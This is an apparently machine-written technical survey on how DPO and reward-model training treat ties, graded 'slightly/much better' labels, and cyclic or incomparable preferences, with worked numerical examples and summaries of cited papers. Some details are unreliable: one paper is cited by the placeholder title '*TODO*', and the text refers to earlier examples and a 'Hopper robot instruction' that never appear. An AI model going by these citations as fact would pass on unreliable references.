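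The later conference version adds experiments with other kinds of ties. According to slides by Chen and colleagues, a tie in the mathematics experiment was a random pair of solutions to a problem that the model had solved correctly in all eight attempts. In a further translation experiment, a tie was a pair that different metrics ranked differently. Chen and colleagues report gains over DPO in both settings. Yet two correct solutions can differ greatly in clarity, and a disagreement between metrics is closer to divided opinion than to indifference. It is encouraging that the same loss helped with all these kinds of ties, but the results don't show how well it would work when people say two responses are "equally good".

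In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with another extension of Bradley–Terry that treats ties as a third outcome. Their method outperformed DPO on Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B.

Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both name the lack of ties labelled by humans as a limitation. Chatbot Arena's votes and the MultiPref annotations include such ties, so an experiment could compare all four treatments on one of these datasets. This is the most useful experiment missing from the literature.

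### Ties as evidence about what doesn't matter

A tie can also carry information that a win cannot. If people find a long answer and a short one equally good, the pair is evidence that the extra length has no value. Suppose longer answers win 70% of the pairs with a winner, only because the better answers in the dataset happen to be longer. A reward model whose only input was length would give the longer answer a margin of 0.85. The developer then adds an equal number of ties in which one answer is longer.

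- Discarding the ties leaves the margin at 0.85.
- Splitting them lowers the longer answer's share to 60% and the margin to 0.41.
- Forcing them, with annotators who choose the longer answer 80% of the time, raises the share to 75% and the margin to 1.10.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyses how DPO learns spurious features, which accompany quality in the training data but don't make an answer better. In a simplified linear model, a spurious feature gets weight either because winners have more of it on average or because it is correlated with a feature that does matter. More data of the same kind doesn't remove either cause. Training on ties whose answers differ in the spurious feature, with the winner's label balanced between them, reduces the weight on that feature without changing the weights on useful features.

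*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a test of tie training on a synthetic task in which a small Llama model chose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Details such as the street number and lobby size were irrelevant but almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. Trained without ties, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, but only 64% of the time when the correlation was reversed. Adding 30% ties, chosen to differ strongly in the irrelevant details and given random winners, raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87% and left it at 92% on similar data. The same number of ties with smaller differences in those details raised accuracy on the reversed data only to 77%.

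A script picked the winners at random in this experiment, so the choices could not favour the longer answer or the grander lobby, as forced human choices can. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the case against forcing. The post treats picking a random winner and entering the pair in both directions as interchangeable, but entering both is safer for a network that memorises single labels.

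Splitting ties reduces this kind of bias but doesn't remove it. In the length example, three split ties for every win would still leave a margin of 0.20. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that balanced ties generally shrink the average bias in the other pairs but don't cancel it. Its method labels every tie against the bias, so that the ties cancel the bias in the other pairs at the start of training. This requires knowing the direction of the bias, whereas splitting ties also reduces bias from features nobody has thought of.

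Some ties help much more than others. If the model already gives the two tied responses equal scores, training on the tie changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on the wins first, then adding the ties with the largest margins, meaning the largest differences between the model's two scores. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. In the paper's experiments, ties selected this way matched the effect of a larger number of randomly chosen ties.

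Researchers who make ties by altering irrelevant features of a preferred answer have good reason to believe that the answers are equal. They can be less sure of ties labelled by human annotators, where a large margin may come from a bias in the model or from an annotator who clicked "equally good" without reading. A developer who selects human ties by their large margins should have a second person check a sample of them.

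### Discarding in published pipelines

Developers of large language models have usually discarded ties. Chen and colleagues quote the 2024 technical reports for Llama 3 and Qwen2. For Llama 3, Meta trained DPO only on pairs in which annotators had called one answer better or significantly better, and dropped pairs with similar answers. For Qwen2, Alibaba's developers sampled several answers from the model and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, which avoids creating close pairs. The conference version of Chen and colleagues' paper, from late 2025, still describes discarding ties as common practice.

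Discarding ties is defensible for several reasons. Clear pairs give a strong signal per unit of computation, and discarding keeps ties of unclear meaning out of the training data. If people's choices follow the Davidson model, discarding doesn't distort the margins. In the experiments on summaries and on translations with BLEURT ties, discarding also led to as good a policy as splitting when each method used its best β. But in the later translation experiment by Chen and colleagues, where ties were pairs that the metrics ranked differently, the tie-aware versions did better than discarding on every metric, again with each method at its best β.

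The argument for discarding ties is stronger for DPO than for a separate reward model, because DPO's implicit rewards usually have no further use after training. A separate reward model goes on to score thousands of new answers, many of them nearly equal in quality, and discarding ties removes the examples that would have taught it to give such answers similar scores. This is why the translation model that discarded ties had margins of about 13 on tied pairs.

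Qwen2's procedure also creates preferences that no annotator expressed. If all the sampled answers to an easy question are equally good, the reward model will still rank one best and one worst, and the policy will learn from whatever differs between them. A minimum score margin would filter out such pairs, but only if the reward model gives equally good answers similar scores.

### A tie-aware reward model for video

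Tie-aware losses are used in at least one industrial setting. *Reward Lightning*, from Tencent's Hunyuan group, trains a reward model to score generated videos, then uses it to train a fast video generator. The data include 30,000 pairs of videos from a single model, compared by five professional annotators, and about 17,000 pairs from different models. Another 12,000 pairs contain one real video and one generated video, and the real video is always the winner. The reward model's preference accuracy exceeded that of earlier models by 11.0% or 14.7%, depending on the type of model.

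The ties are hard to credit for this, because the main training objective, as printed, has no tie term, even though the description names a Rao–Kupper loss. The objective consists of the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and a cap on the margins of lopsided pairs, such as those with a real video. The cap is a running average of the margins on the closer pairs, and a lopsided pair has no further effect once its margin exceeds the cap. The developers found that without the cap, the model learned superficial signs that a video was generated and became less sensitive to small differences between similar videos.

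Like a tie, the cap stops the loss from increasing a margin merely because one item was labeled the winner. But it only applies to pairs that the developer already knows are lopsided, and it cannot identify pairs of similar videos where the rater chose arbitrarily.

### A rule for choosing

For ties that mean "equally good", splitting is a sensible default. It takes one line of code, cannot reverse the order of two answers, and fits a recognised tie model. Splitting roughly halves the margins when ties are common, so a developer who switches to it from discarding should lower β or at least retune it.

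Modelling ties explicitly is worth the extra work if the tie rate differs greatly between kinds of prompts, or if someone will read the margins as probabilities, for example to decide when two answers are close enough to count as equal. The developer should then compare the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models on held-out labels, since the wrong one can distort the margins as much as discarding ties does.

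Discarding ties makes sense when nobody can establish what they mean. It is also defensible for DPO when data is plentiful and only the order of clearly different answers matters. Forcing a choice has no advantage once a tie label exists. If the only available data are forced choices, adding a second and third annotator on the pairs with the smallest margins will help more than a correction formula, because their votes can contradict a guess by the first annotator.

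## Using graded labels from "much better" to "about equal"

Many annotation forms ask how much better the winning answer is. Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" give more information than a plain win. Whether ties end up in the middle of the scale, which seems the natural place for them, depends on the form and the training loss.

### What the middle of the scale contains

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They scored these grades from 1 to 3, with a minus sign if the first answer won. Annotators could reject both answers as invalid but had no "equal" option, because the team wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings. The guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers, so those who followed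 this rule recorded ties as preferences for brevity. Some annotators still wrote in their comments that the answers were equal.

The processed data nevertheless contain a 0 for 22% of the pairs. Three to five people graded each pair. The team took the three most similar grades, dropped the pair if those grades were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average. Nobody could give a grade of 0, so an average that rounds to 0 requires both negative and positive grades, and the two-point limit allows only −1 and 1. With three annotators, a zero therefore always means that two people slightly preferred one answer and the third slightly preferred the other.

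Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left pairs scored zero out of training. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same scale for more than 40,000 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They also trained without the zeros, but released those pairs with the label "A = B". Developers who treat them as ties are training on mild disagreement rather than indifference.

The filtering also makes annotators look more consistent than they were. The raw HelpSteer2 grades scored 0.49 on a measure of agreement where 1 means all grades match and 0 is chance level. Keeping only similar grades raised this to 0.84, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.88.

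A grade can also mean different things in different parts of a dataset. In HelpSteer3, grades for general, scientific and programming prompts clustered around "better" in either direction, while those for multilingual prompts clustered around 0. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the two annotation companies trained their annotators differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier, since they came from an older source. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because the company that supplied annotators for the first group had also supplied them for HelpSteer2, where grades clustered around 0, and the programming prompts came from the same older source as the multilingual ones.

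### Three ways to adjust the Bradley–Terry loss

The simplest methods keep the Bradley–Terry loss and adjust it for the grade. In the examples below, the label is "much better" and d, the winner's score minus the loser's, is currently 1, so the unadjusted loss is 0.31.

**Margin loss.** When Meta's developers trained reward models for Llama 2, they subtracted a number m from the margin d, so the loss was −log σ(d − m). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists one set of values Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With m = 3, the loss in the example is 2.13, and the margin has to reach 4 before the loss falls to 0.31. With m = 0, the formula is the ordinary loss, so a near-tie counts as a full win for the answer the annotator chose.

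The margin loss has the same form as the Rao–Kupper loss for a win, with m in place of log θ, but it doesn't come from a probability distribution over the labels. When two responses have equal scores, the probabilities it implies for the eight possible labels (four grades in each direction) add up to 1.87 instead of 1.

**Scaled loss.** Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the grade m, giving −m log σ(d). For "much better", m = 3, which has the same effect as entering the pair three times. The loss in the example is then 0.94. For "about equal", m = 0, so the pair adds nothing to the loss.

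Scaling the loss by grade changes the best-fitting margin only when annotators give different grades to the same pair. If 73% of annotators choose B and everyone gives the same grade, the margin is 1 whether that grade is "slightly better" or "much better", so weaker preferences don't get smaller margins. Suppose instead that 60 people find B slightly better and 40 find A much better. The ordinary loss puts B ahead by 0.41. If the scaled loss gives "slightly better" a weight of 1 and "much better" a weight of 3, B gets a total of 60 and A gets 120, which puts A ahead by 0.69. Developers should know that the scaled loss can let strong preferences outweigh a majority, though they may want that.

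A third method, **soft labels**, converts each grade into a probability p that the named winner is better. The loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). Afsharrad and colleagues use 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for the four grades. In the example, the loss is 0.36. Each grade has a target margin of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94 for the strongest grade and 0.62 for the weakest. "About equal" has p = 0.5 and a target of 0, which is the same as splitting the tie.

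The table shows how strongly a label pushes the margin up (or, if negative, pulls it down).

| Loss | "Much better", margin 1 | "Slightly better", margin 3 | "About equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.05 | No place for it |
| Margin | 0.88 | 0.12 | A full win for the named answer |
| Scaled | 0.81 | 0.05 | Discarded |
| Soft labels | 0.22 | −0.20 | Split |

Only soft labels reduce the gap between two responses' scores when it is too large for a slight preference. The margin and scaled losses use the grade to push the scores apart more strongly, but neither penalizes a gap for being too large.

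Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher on each of 2,985 prompts. The ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. The gap is small, and the team picked each model's final checkpoint by its RewardBench score. When they used the same three losses in DPO, the resulting policies scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. That difference is well within the margin of error.

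### Learning the thresholds

All three adjustments require someone to choose the numbers for each grade. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn these numbers from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories.

The idea gives the Rao–Kupper judge more thresholds. With a seven-level scale there are three, c₁ < c₂ < c₃. An estimated margin within c₁ of zero gives "about equal", one between c₁ and c₂ gives "slightly better", one between c₂ and c₃ gives "better", and anything beyond c₃ gives "much better". If d is the margin of B over A, then

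- P(B much better) = σ(d − c₃)
- P(B better) = σ(d − c₂) − σ(d − c₃)
- P(B slightly better) = σ(d − c₁) − σ(d − c₂)
- P(about equal) = σ(d + c₁) − σ(d − c₁)

and the formulas for A are the same with −d in place of d. With thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and a margin of 1, B is much better with probability 12%, better with 26% and slightly better with 24%. The answers are about equal with probability 20%, and A wins by some amount with 18%. The loss is the negative log probability of the label, and training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores.

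If the form has only three levels, c₁ is the only threshold. B then wins with probability σ(d − c₁), A wins with probability σ(−d − c₁), and they tie with the remaining probability. Setting c₁ = log θ gives the Rao–Kupper model. A developer who uses Rao–Kupper can therefore add grades by adding thresholds, without changing what a tie means.

This version uses the same thresholds in both directions. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried separate thresholds, because people may be more reluctant to praise than to criticise. But "A is slightly better than B" is the same judgment as "B is slightly worse than A", so separate thresholds can only capture effects of the order in which the answers appear. In HelpSteer2, the second answer won 41.6% of the pairs and the first won 36.5%. This may be an order effect, although stronger models may also have written more of the second answers.

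They tested another loss that adds a penalty for each threshold on the wrong side of the margin. As printed, this all-threshold loss gives "about equal" and "slightly better" the same penalty when the first answer wins. Unless implementers correct the formula, the model will learn to treat those slight preferences as ties.

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Suppose a pair has a margin of 1 and the label "slightly better", with thresholds c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 1.5. The label has a probability of 24% and a loss of 1.41. Multiplying all scores and thresholds by 10 moves the margin to 10 and the thresholds to 5 and 15. The margin is still between the thresholds, but the judge's error is now small compared with the distance to either one, so the probability rises to 99% and the loss falls to 0.01.

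Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this always happens when every training margin lies in its correct interval. Stretching the scores and thresholds further always lowers the loss, so no finite values minimize it. The three-answer example with an estimated θ failed for the same reason. A large network can put nearly all its training margins in the correct intervals, and in their experiments the thresholds and rewards kept growing.

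Adding λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss stops the thresholds from growing. Values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best. The penalty also limits most margins, because they have to stay between two thresholds. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss still falls as the margin grows, as the Bradley–Terry loss does.

### How well learned thresholds work

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested each on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark in which the worse answer may differ from the better one by a single word. This gives 12 combinations of model, training data and benchmark. The table shows how many of these each method won and its mean accuracy over all 12, calculated from the published results.

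| Method | Combinations won | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, symmetric thresholds | 7 | 71.1% |
| Scaled loss | 2 | 69.4% |
| Margin loss | 1 | 69.1% |
| All-threshold loss | 1 | 68.0% |
| Ordinal regression, separate thresholds | 0 | 67.6% |
| Soft labels | 1 | 66.8% |

Symmetric thresholds are the best single choice here, but the simple adjustments scored highest in four of the 12 combinations. Each result comes from one random seed, and an experiment with corrupted labels suggests that results vary by several points between runs. When the researchers moved 75% of the training labels up or down by one level, RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.8%, but when they moved all of them, it was 84.6%. A lead of less than two points could be partly luck. The same experiment suggests that scores on these benchmarks depend on which answer a model rates higher and hardly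 at all on how much higher.

A separate comparison with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, using Llama and HelpSteer2, looks more impressive. The ordinal model misranked 282 pairs on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the Bradley–Terry model. Its mean error margin, the amount by which the worse answer's score exceeded the better one's, was 0.50, compared with 3.83. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model's remaining errors are mild and mostly concern ambiguous pairs.

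The drop in the number of errors is real, since rescaling the scores can't change which answer ranks higher, but the drop in their size may largely reflect a smaller reward scale. The threshold penalty holds down the ordinal model's scores, while nothing limits the Bradley–Terry model's. Dividing all the Bradley–Terry scores by 7.6 would also bring the mean error margin to 0.50 without correcting any errors, and a developer could offset the change by dividing β by 7.6. The largest error margins, about 20 for Bradley–Terry and 2.5 for the ordinal model, also suggest a difference in scale, since each is roughly five times its model's mean. A fair comparison would divide each model's error margins by its typical margin on correctly ranked pairs.

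Long training may also have put Bradley–Terry at a disadvantage. Afsharrad and colleagues trained their models for up to eight passes through the data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry overfitted HelpSteer2 after a single pass, though their model was much larger.

### Predicting the grade

A model with thresholds can also predict the grade. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The paper also reports higher figures, about 55% and 85%, on HelpSteer3 validation data.

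A model that always answered "about equal" would be exactly right for 22% of pairs and within one level for 55%, going by the shares in the full HelpSteer2 dataset. The learned model does better, but not by a wide margin.

Afsharrad and colleagues also took models trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, froze their scores and fitted thresholds afterwards. These models predicted the exact level only 11% to 16% of the time and came within one level 37% to 49% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that scores and thresholds must be learned together. But all three models did worse than the constant guess, which suggests a problem with how the researchers fitted the thresholds. They used margins on the training pairs, which the networks had partly memorised. Thresholds fitted to held-out pairs might have done much better, and fitting them afterwards is still less work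 than joint training for a developer who already has a reward model.

None of this shows how well the method learns indifference. The training and test sets add up to 9,125 pairs, which is the size of HelpSteer2 when pairs whose preference scores averaged to zero are included. The "about equal" labels therefore seem to be the two-to-one splits described above. If so, the model learned to predict mild disagreement among annotators who had no option to mark two answers as equal.

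### Grades as estimates of a vote

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offers a justification for soft labels. It scores labels from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and assumes that a pair's average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. The paper calls this assumption "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's 1907 report that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was only a pound off.

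For ties, the assumption means that indifferent people would split evenly if forced to choose. For example, if 60% of people choose answer A and 40% declare a tie, then 80% should choose A when there is no tie option, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The assumption is harder to defend for grades. If everyone finds A slightly better, everyone would choose A, but if "slightly better" is labeled 0.75, the average label is 0.75 instead of 1. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. That would make the numbers consistent, but annotators would have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

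If the assumption holds, every scale leads to the same reward model with unlimited data, because the soft-label loss is linear in the label. With limited data, finer labels have an advantage because they are less noisy. In the example, a forced choice is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. The label with a tie option is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 otherwise, so its variance is 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. This complexity is never higher for graded labels than for forced choices, which gives a tighter bound on the gap between training and test performance.

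Their experiments simulated annotators by using a large reward model to supply the true share for each pair and an algorithm to draw labels from it. RewardBench accuracy for a small Llama model rose from 76.7% with forced choices to 80.2% with a tie option and 81.0% with five levels. For a small Gemma model, it rose from 82.4% to 85.8% in both cases. The simulation is close to a best case, though, because when the true share was above one half, the simulated annotators could declare a tie or choose the better answer, but never the worse one. Real annotators with a tie button still sometimes choose the worse answer.

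Another experiment kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the proportion of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama, similar data | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, similar data | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

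A moderate share of ties helped slightly on data similar to the training set and made no consistent difference on RewardBench. Training on ties alone failed, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score. Replacing three quarters of the wins with ties lost almost no accuracy. In practice, a developer would add ties to the existing data rather than replace wins with them, so this is a harder test of ties than normal use.

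Liu, Pan and colleagues object to the Rao–Kupper model because it adds a parameter to tune, predicts tie probabilities that reinforcement learning doesn't need, and would require more parameters for more levels. Ordinal regression partly answers these objections by learning the thresholds. Soft labels also involve choices. The proposed guideline sets "slightly better" at 75%, but the experiments used 80%. Scoring a tie as 0.5 splits it evenly between the two answers, which amounts to using a Davidson model in which equally good answers tie half the time.

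### A distribution over grades for each answer

The methods so far grade the difference between two answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that instead grades each answer separately and represents uncertainty about the grade. A language model takes the prompt and one answer as input, and its next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 become a distribution over the answer's quality. The probability that B beats A is the chance that a grade drawn from B's distribution is higher than one drawn independently from A's.

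Such a model can represent ties because both draws can give the same grade. If each answer has an even chance of a 5 or a 6, they tie with probability 0.5, and each wins with probability 0.25. The tie probability depends on how spread out the predicted grades are. Two answers certain to get a 6 always tie, while two answers whose grades are spread evenly from 1 to 9 tie one time in nine. A model that gives each answer a single score and uses a fixed tie parameter can't distinguish these cases.

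The published method does not train on pairs labeled as ties. Its loss is the negative log probability that the winner's grade is strictly higher, so a tie counts as an error on every training pair. Adding tie labels would be easy, since the probability of equal grades is a sum of nine products.

Even then, the model could treat divided opinion as indifference. Suppose half of all people would give A an 8 and B a 2, and the other half would do the reverse. Each answer's distribution is then half 2 and half 8. Because the model draws the two grades independently, it predicts a tie half the time, although everyone has a strong preference.

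To score answers for reinforcement learning, the method uses the average grade, which is again a single number. Using the most likely grade instead produced many ties and lowered benchmark performance by 8.7% to 17.5%. Every benchmark pair has a winner, so this drop shows that nine grades are too coarse to rank such pairs, but not that the ties were wrong. With the average grade, the new loss beat the Bradley–Terry loss by 1.1% to 2.1% on the same 32-billion-parameter model.

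An extension uses labels of good, normal or bad to steer each answer's grade towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. This gives the grades a fixed meaning, which an ordinary reward model's scores lack. Two bad answers can both receive low grades, so a developer could use "both are bad" votes, which a margin alone can't represent.

### Which loss to start with

Soft labels are the easiest way to use grades if the form includes "about equal", because they add no parameters to train and give ties a target margin of 0. If several people judge some of the pairs, the developer can measure the soft labels for the other grades. For example, suppose that when one annotator calls an answer slightly better, the other annotators of that pair prefer the same answer 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Then 0.7 is a reasonable value for "slightly better". With this method, the developer doesn't have to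 choose values arbitrarily or ask annotators to predict a vote.

Learned thresholds are worth the extra work when someone needs the probability of each grade, or when groups of annotators use the scale differently, as they may have in HelpSteer3. Each group can then have its own thresholds while all groups share one set of scores. If the annotation form has no "equal" option, neither method can supply one, and the developer should exclude zeros that come from averaging labels or mark them as disagreement.

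## When a single score cannot fit the preferences

Thresholds and grades change how the difference between two scores becomes a label, but each answer still has a single score. A single score can't represent answers that annotators are unable to rank because they are good in different ways, or strict preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Giving each answer several scores solves the first problem, but cycles require a model that scores pairs of answers.

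### Two patterns that no threshold allows

Suppose a user newly diagnosed with diabetes asks what they can eat, and an annotator compares five answers. Three are blunt and contain zero, one and two mistakes (Blunt-0, Blunt-1 and Blunt-2). The other two are kind but contain three and four mistakes (Kind-3 and Kind-4). The annotator cannot weigh accuracy against tone, so they rank two answers only if one is at least as good as the other in both. Every comparison between a blunt answer and a kind one therefore ends in a tie.

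If a fixed threshold of 1 separates ties from wins, no scores can reproduce these labels, for two reasons.

- **Three wins and an outsider.** Blunt-0 beats Blunt-1, Blunt-1 beats Blunt-2, and Blunt-0 also beats Blunt-2, but all three tie with Kind-3. As in the earlier example of a fourth answer that ties with both ends of a chain, the wins require a gap of more than 2 and the ties allow at most 2.
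- **Two separate wins.** Blunt-0 beats Blunt-1 and Kind-3 beats Kind-4, but every blunt answer ties with every kind one. This breaks Scott and Suppes's second condition, which requires Blunt-0 to beat Kind-4 or Kind-3 to beat Blunt-1.

Changing the threshold only rescales the scores. Scott and Suppes's theorem implies that these two patterns are the only obstacles as long as strict preference is transitive. Of the 729 possible ways to label the pairs among four answers, 24 have the first pattern and 12 have the second. Giving each answer an interval instead of a single score can fit the first pattern, because a wide interval for Kind-3 can overlap the intervals of all three blunt answers, but intervals can't fit the second pattern.

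If strict preference isn't transitive, three answers are enough to rule out a single score with a fixed threshold for ties. When raters prefer C to B and B to A, C's score must exceed A's by more than twice the threshold, so the model cannot treat C and A as tied.

### Telling the patterns from noise

Careless or uncertain labels also produce both patterns. If four answers are equally good and an annotator follows the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3, each pattern appears in 4.7% of label sets. A single occurrence of either pattern is therefore weak evidence that answers are incomparable.

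A better test is to have one annotator label all six pairs among four answers and, if the labels form one of the two patterns, label them again a few days later in a new order. If the annotator's choices follow a Rao–Kupper or Davidson model with independent errors, the probability of getting the same labels again is at most 1/16, whatever the scores and the tie parameter. Either pattern is most likely when the scores give two of its wins and two of its ties the same margin. At any one margin, the probability of a win times the probability of a tie is at most 1/4. This product appears twice in the pattern's probability, which is therefore at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

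An annotator who can't weigh tone against accuracy will reproduce all six labels 53% of the time if they repeat each label 90% of the time, and 26% of the time if they repeat each label 80% of the time. Across 40 repeated sets, annotators with 90% consistency would produce about 21 exact repeats, while a threshold model predicts at most two or three on average.

The test can mislead if annotators remember their earlier labels or misread the same answer both times. It also must use one person's labels, because pooling people who weigh tone differently can create the same patterns. If the form has a "cannot weigh them" option, the developer can check whether annotators chose it for the ties in the recurring patterns.

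### One score for each dimension

A vector reward gives each answer several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for tone. One answer beats another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Two answers are equal if all their scores match, and incomparable if each is ahead on some dimension.

Two scores reproduce all ten judgments about the five diabetes answers. Dushnik and Miller's work implies that a vector with enough dimensions can represent any partial order. But each added dimension leaves fewer pairs ranked. If the dimensions are independent, the chance that one of two random answers scores higher on every dimension is 50% with two dimensions and only 6% with five. Real qualities tend to be correlated, which leaves more pairs ranked, but a long list of criteria can still give a policy little to learn from.

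Reinforcement learning also needs a single number. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that reward models with several dimensions, such as ArmoRM, still combine them into one score for the final decision. Suppose Blunt-0 scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for tone, while Kind-3 scores 1 and 2.5. With equal weights, Blunt-0 leads by 0.25. If tone counts for 70%, Kind-3 leads by 0.45. At β = 0.1, equal weights multiply the odds of Blunt-0 against Kind-3 by 12, while the 70% weight on tone divides them by 90. The policy therefore depends heavily on how much tone should count, which the annotator declined to say.

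A single score cannot give every incomparable pair here a margin of 0, which might seem fairer because training would then leave the odds between them unchanged. Margins of 0 between Kind-3 and both Blunt-0 and Blunt-1 would force a margin of 0 between the two blunt answers, even though one is clearly better. A developer can instead set a minimum level of accuracy and reward tone only above it, or let users choose the weights. With either option, someone still has to decide what matters more, but at least they do so openly.

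### Where cycles come from

If preferring one response to another means it scores at least as high on every dimension, vectors of scores can't represent a cycle. When A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, all three must have the same scores. Cycles in preference data have three main sources, which need different remedies.

Majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's ranking is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the classic example named after the Marquis de Condorcet. One third of people rank three answers A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

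A reward model can agree with every majority exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. When the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers were drawn at random, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. With three or more labellers, the probability of a cycle among the answers approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that people draw their rankings from a Luce model, and under that model one score per answer fits the whole population exactly. Each answer has a weight, and people fill the places from the top, choosing among the remaining answers with probability proportional to weight. The chance that a random person ranks X above Y is then X's weight divided by the sum of both weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The cycles arise because a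 fixed panel of labellers is a small sample, and with enough answers, the panel's majority will prefer the lower-weight answer in some close comparisons.

A single annotator who judges answers on several criteria can also produce a cycle. Suppose three answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on tone; and C, A, B on brevity. An annotator who picks whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

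*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such cycles among language models compared on measures such as accuracy, speed and output length. A measure counted as a vote for one model over another only if the difference between them exceeded a small tolerance. On the MMLU knowledge test, the results suggest that cycles are widespread when accuracy and efficiency measures are combined. The search counted an MMLU subject as cyclic if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models. The result therefore shows that cycles are easy to find, but it doesn't show that a typical comparison belongs to one.

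The best-known experiment on individuals is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people pairs of gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Between neighbouring gambles, the prize differed by 25 cents and the chance of winning by 1 in 24, which was shown as a barely larger sector on a wheel. Several participants chose the larger prize when the chances looked alike, but the better chance of winning when they compared the two ends of the series. Their choices formed a cycle, much as they would under the Hopper robot instruction that used height to break rough ties on distance. Tversky had selected eight of 18 volunteers because they had shown signs of this behaviour, so the experiment shows that such people exist but not how common they are.

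Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober challenged this reading in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Tversky had people choose repeatedly from each pair and looked at which option they chose more often. A person whose ranking is consistent at every moment but changes from one moment to the next can fail that test, just as a group of consistent people can. Regenwetter and colleagues found that a mixture of consistent rankings could explain the choices of almost all participants, both in earlier data and in a new experiment.

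The core of their test is simple enough to use on annotators. Any ranking of three answers agrees with at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If everyone has a consistent ranking, the shares of people who accept each statement add up to at most 2. In Condorcet's example, they add up to exactly 2. With a cycle of 80% majorities, they add up to 2.4, which requires at least 40% of people to have given cyclic labels themselves. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a related idea to a language model's choices and explains cycles with a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models.

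**Noise.** Forced choices among three equal answers produce a cycle a quarter of the time, as in the coin-flip example. Cycles are rarer when the answers clearly differ. If forced choices follow Bradley–Terry, they form a cycle 13% of the time when the three answers' scores are spaced 1 apart, and 3% of the time when they are spaced 2 apart.

Under Bradley–Terry, noise is equally likely to produce a cycle in either direction, whatever the scores, because the odds of the three wins multiply to 1 around any cycle of three responses. If the preferences are truly cyclic and each holds 80% of the time, the labels form a cycle in the preferred direction 51% of the time and in the other direction only 0.8% of the time. A developer who collects repeated labels on the same triples can look for this imbalance.

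### What Bradley–Terry does with a cycle

Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A, and annotators compare each pair equally often. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the best-fitting scores must make each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual average win rate. Here that average is 50% for every answer, so the scores are equal, as they were for the 70% majorities in the earlier example.

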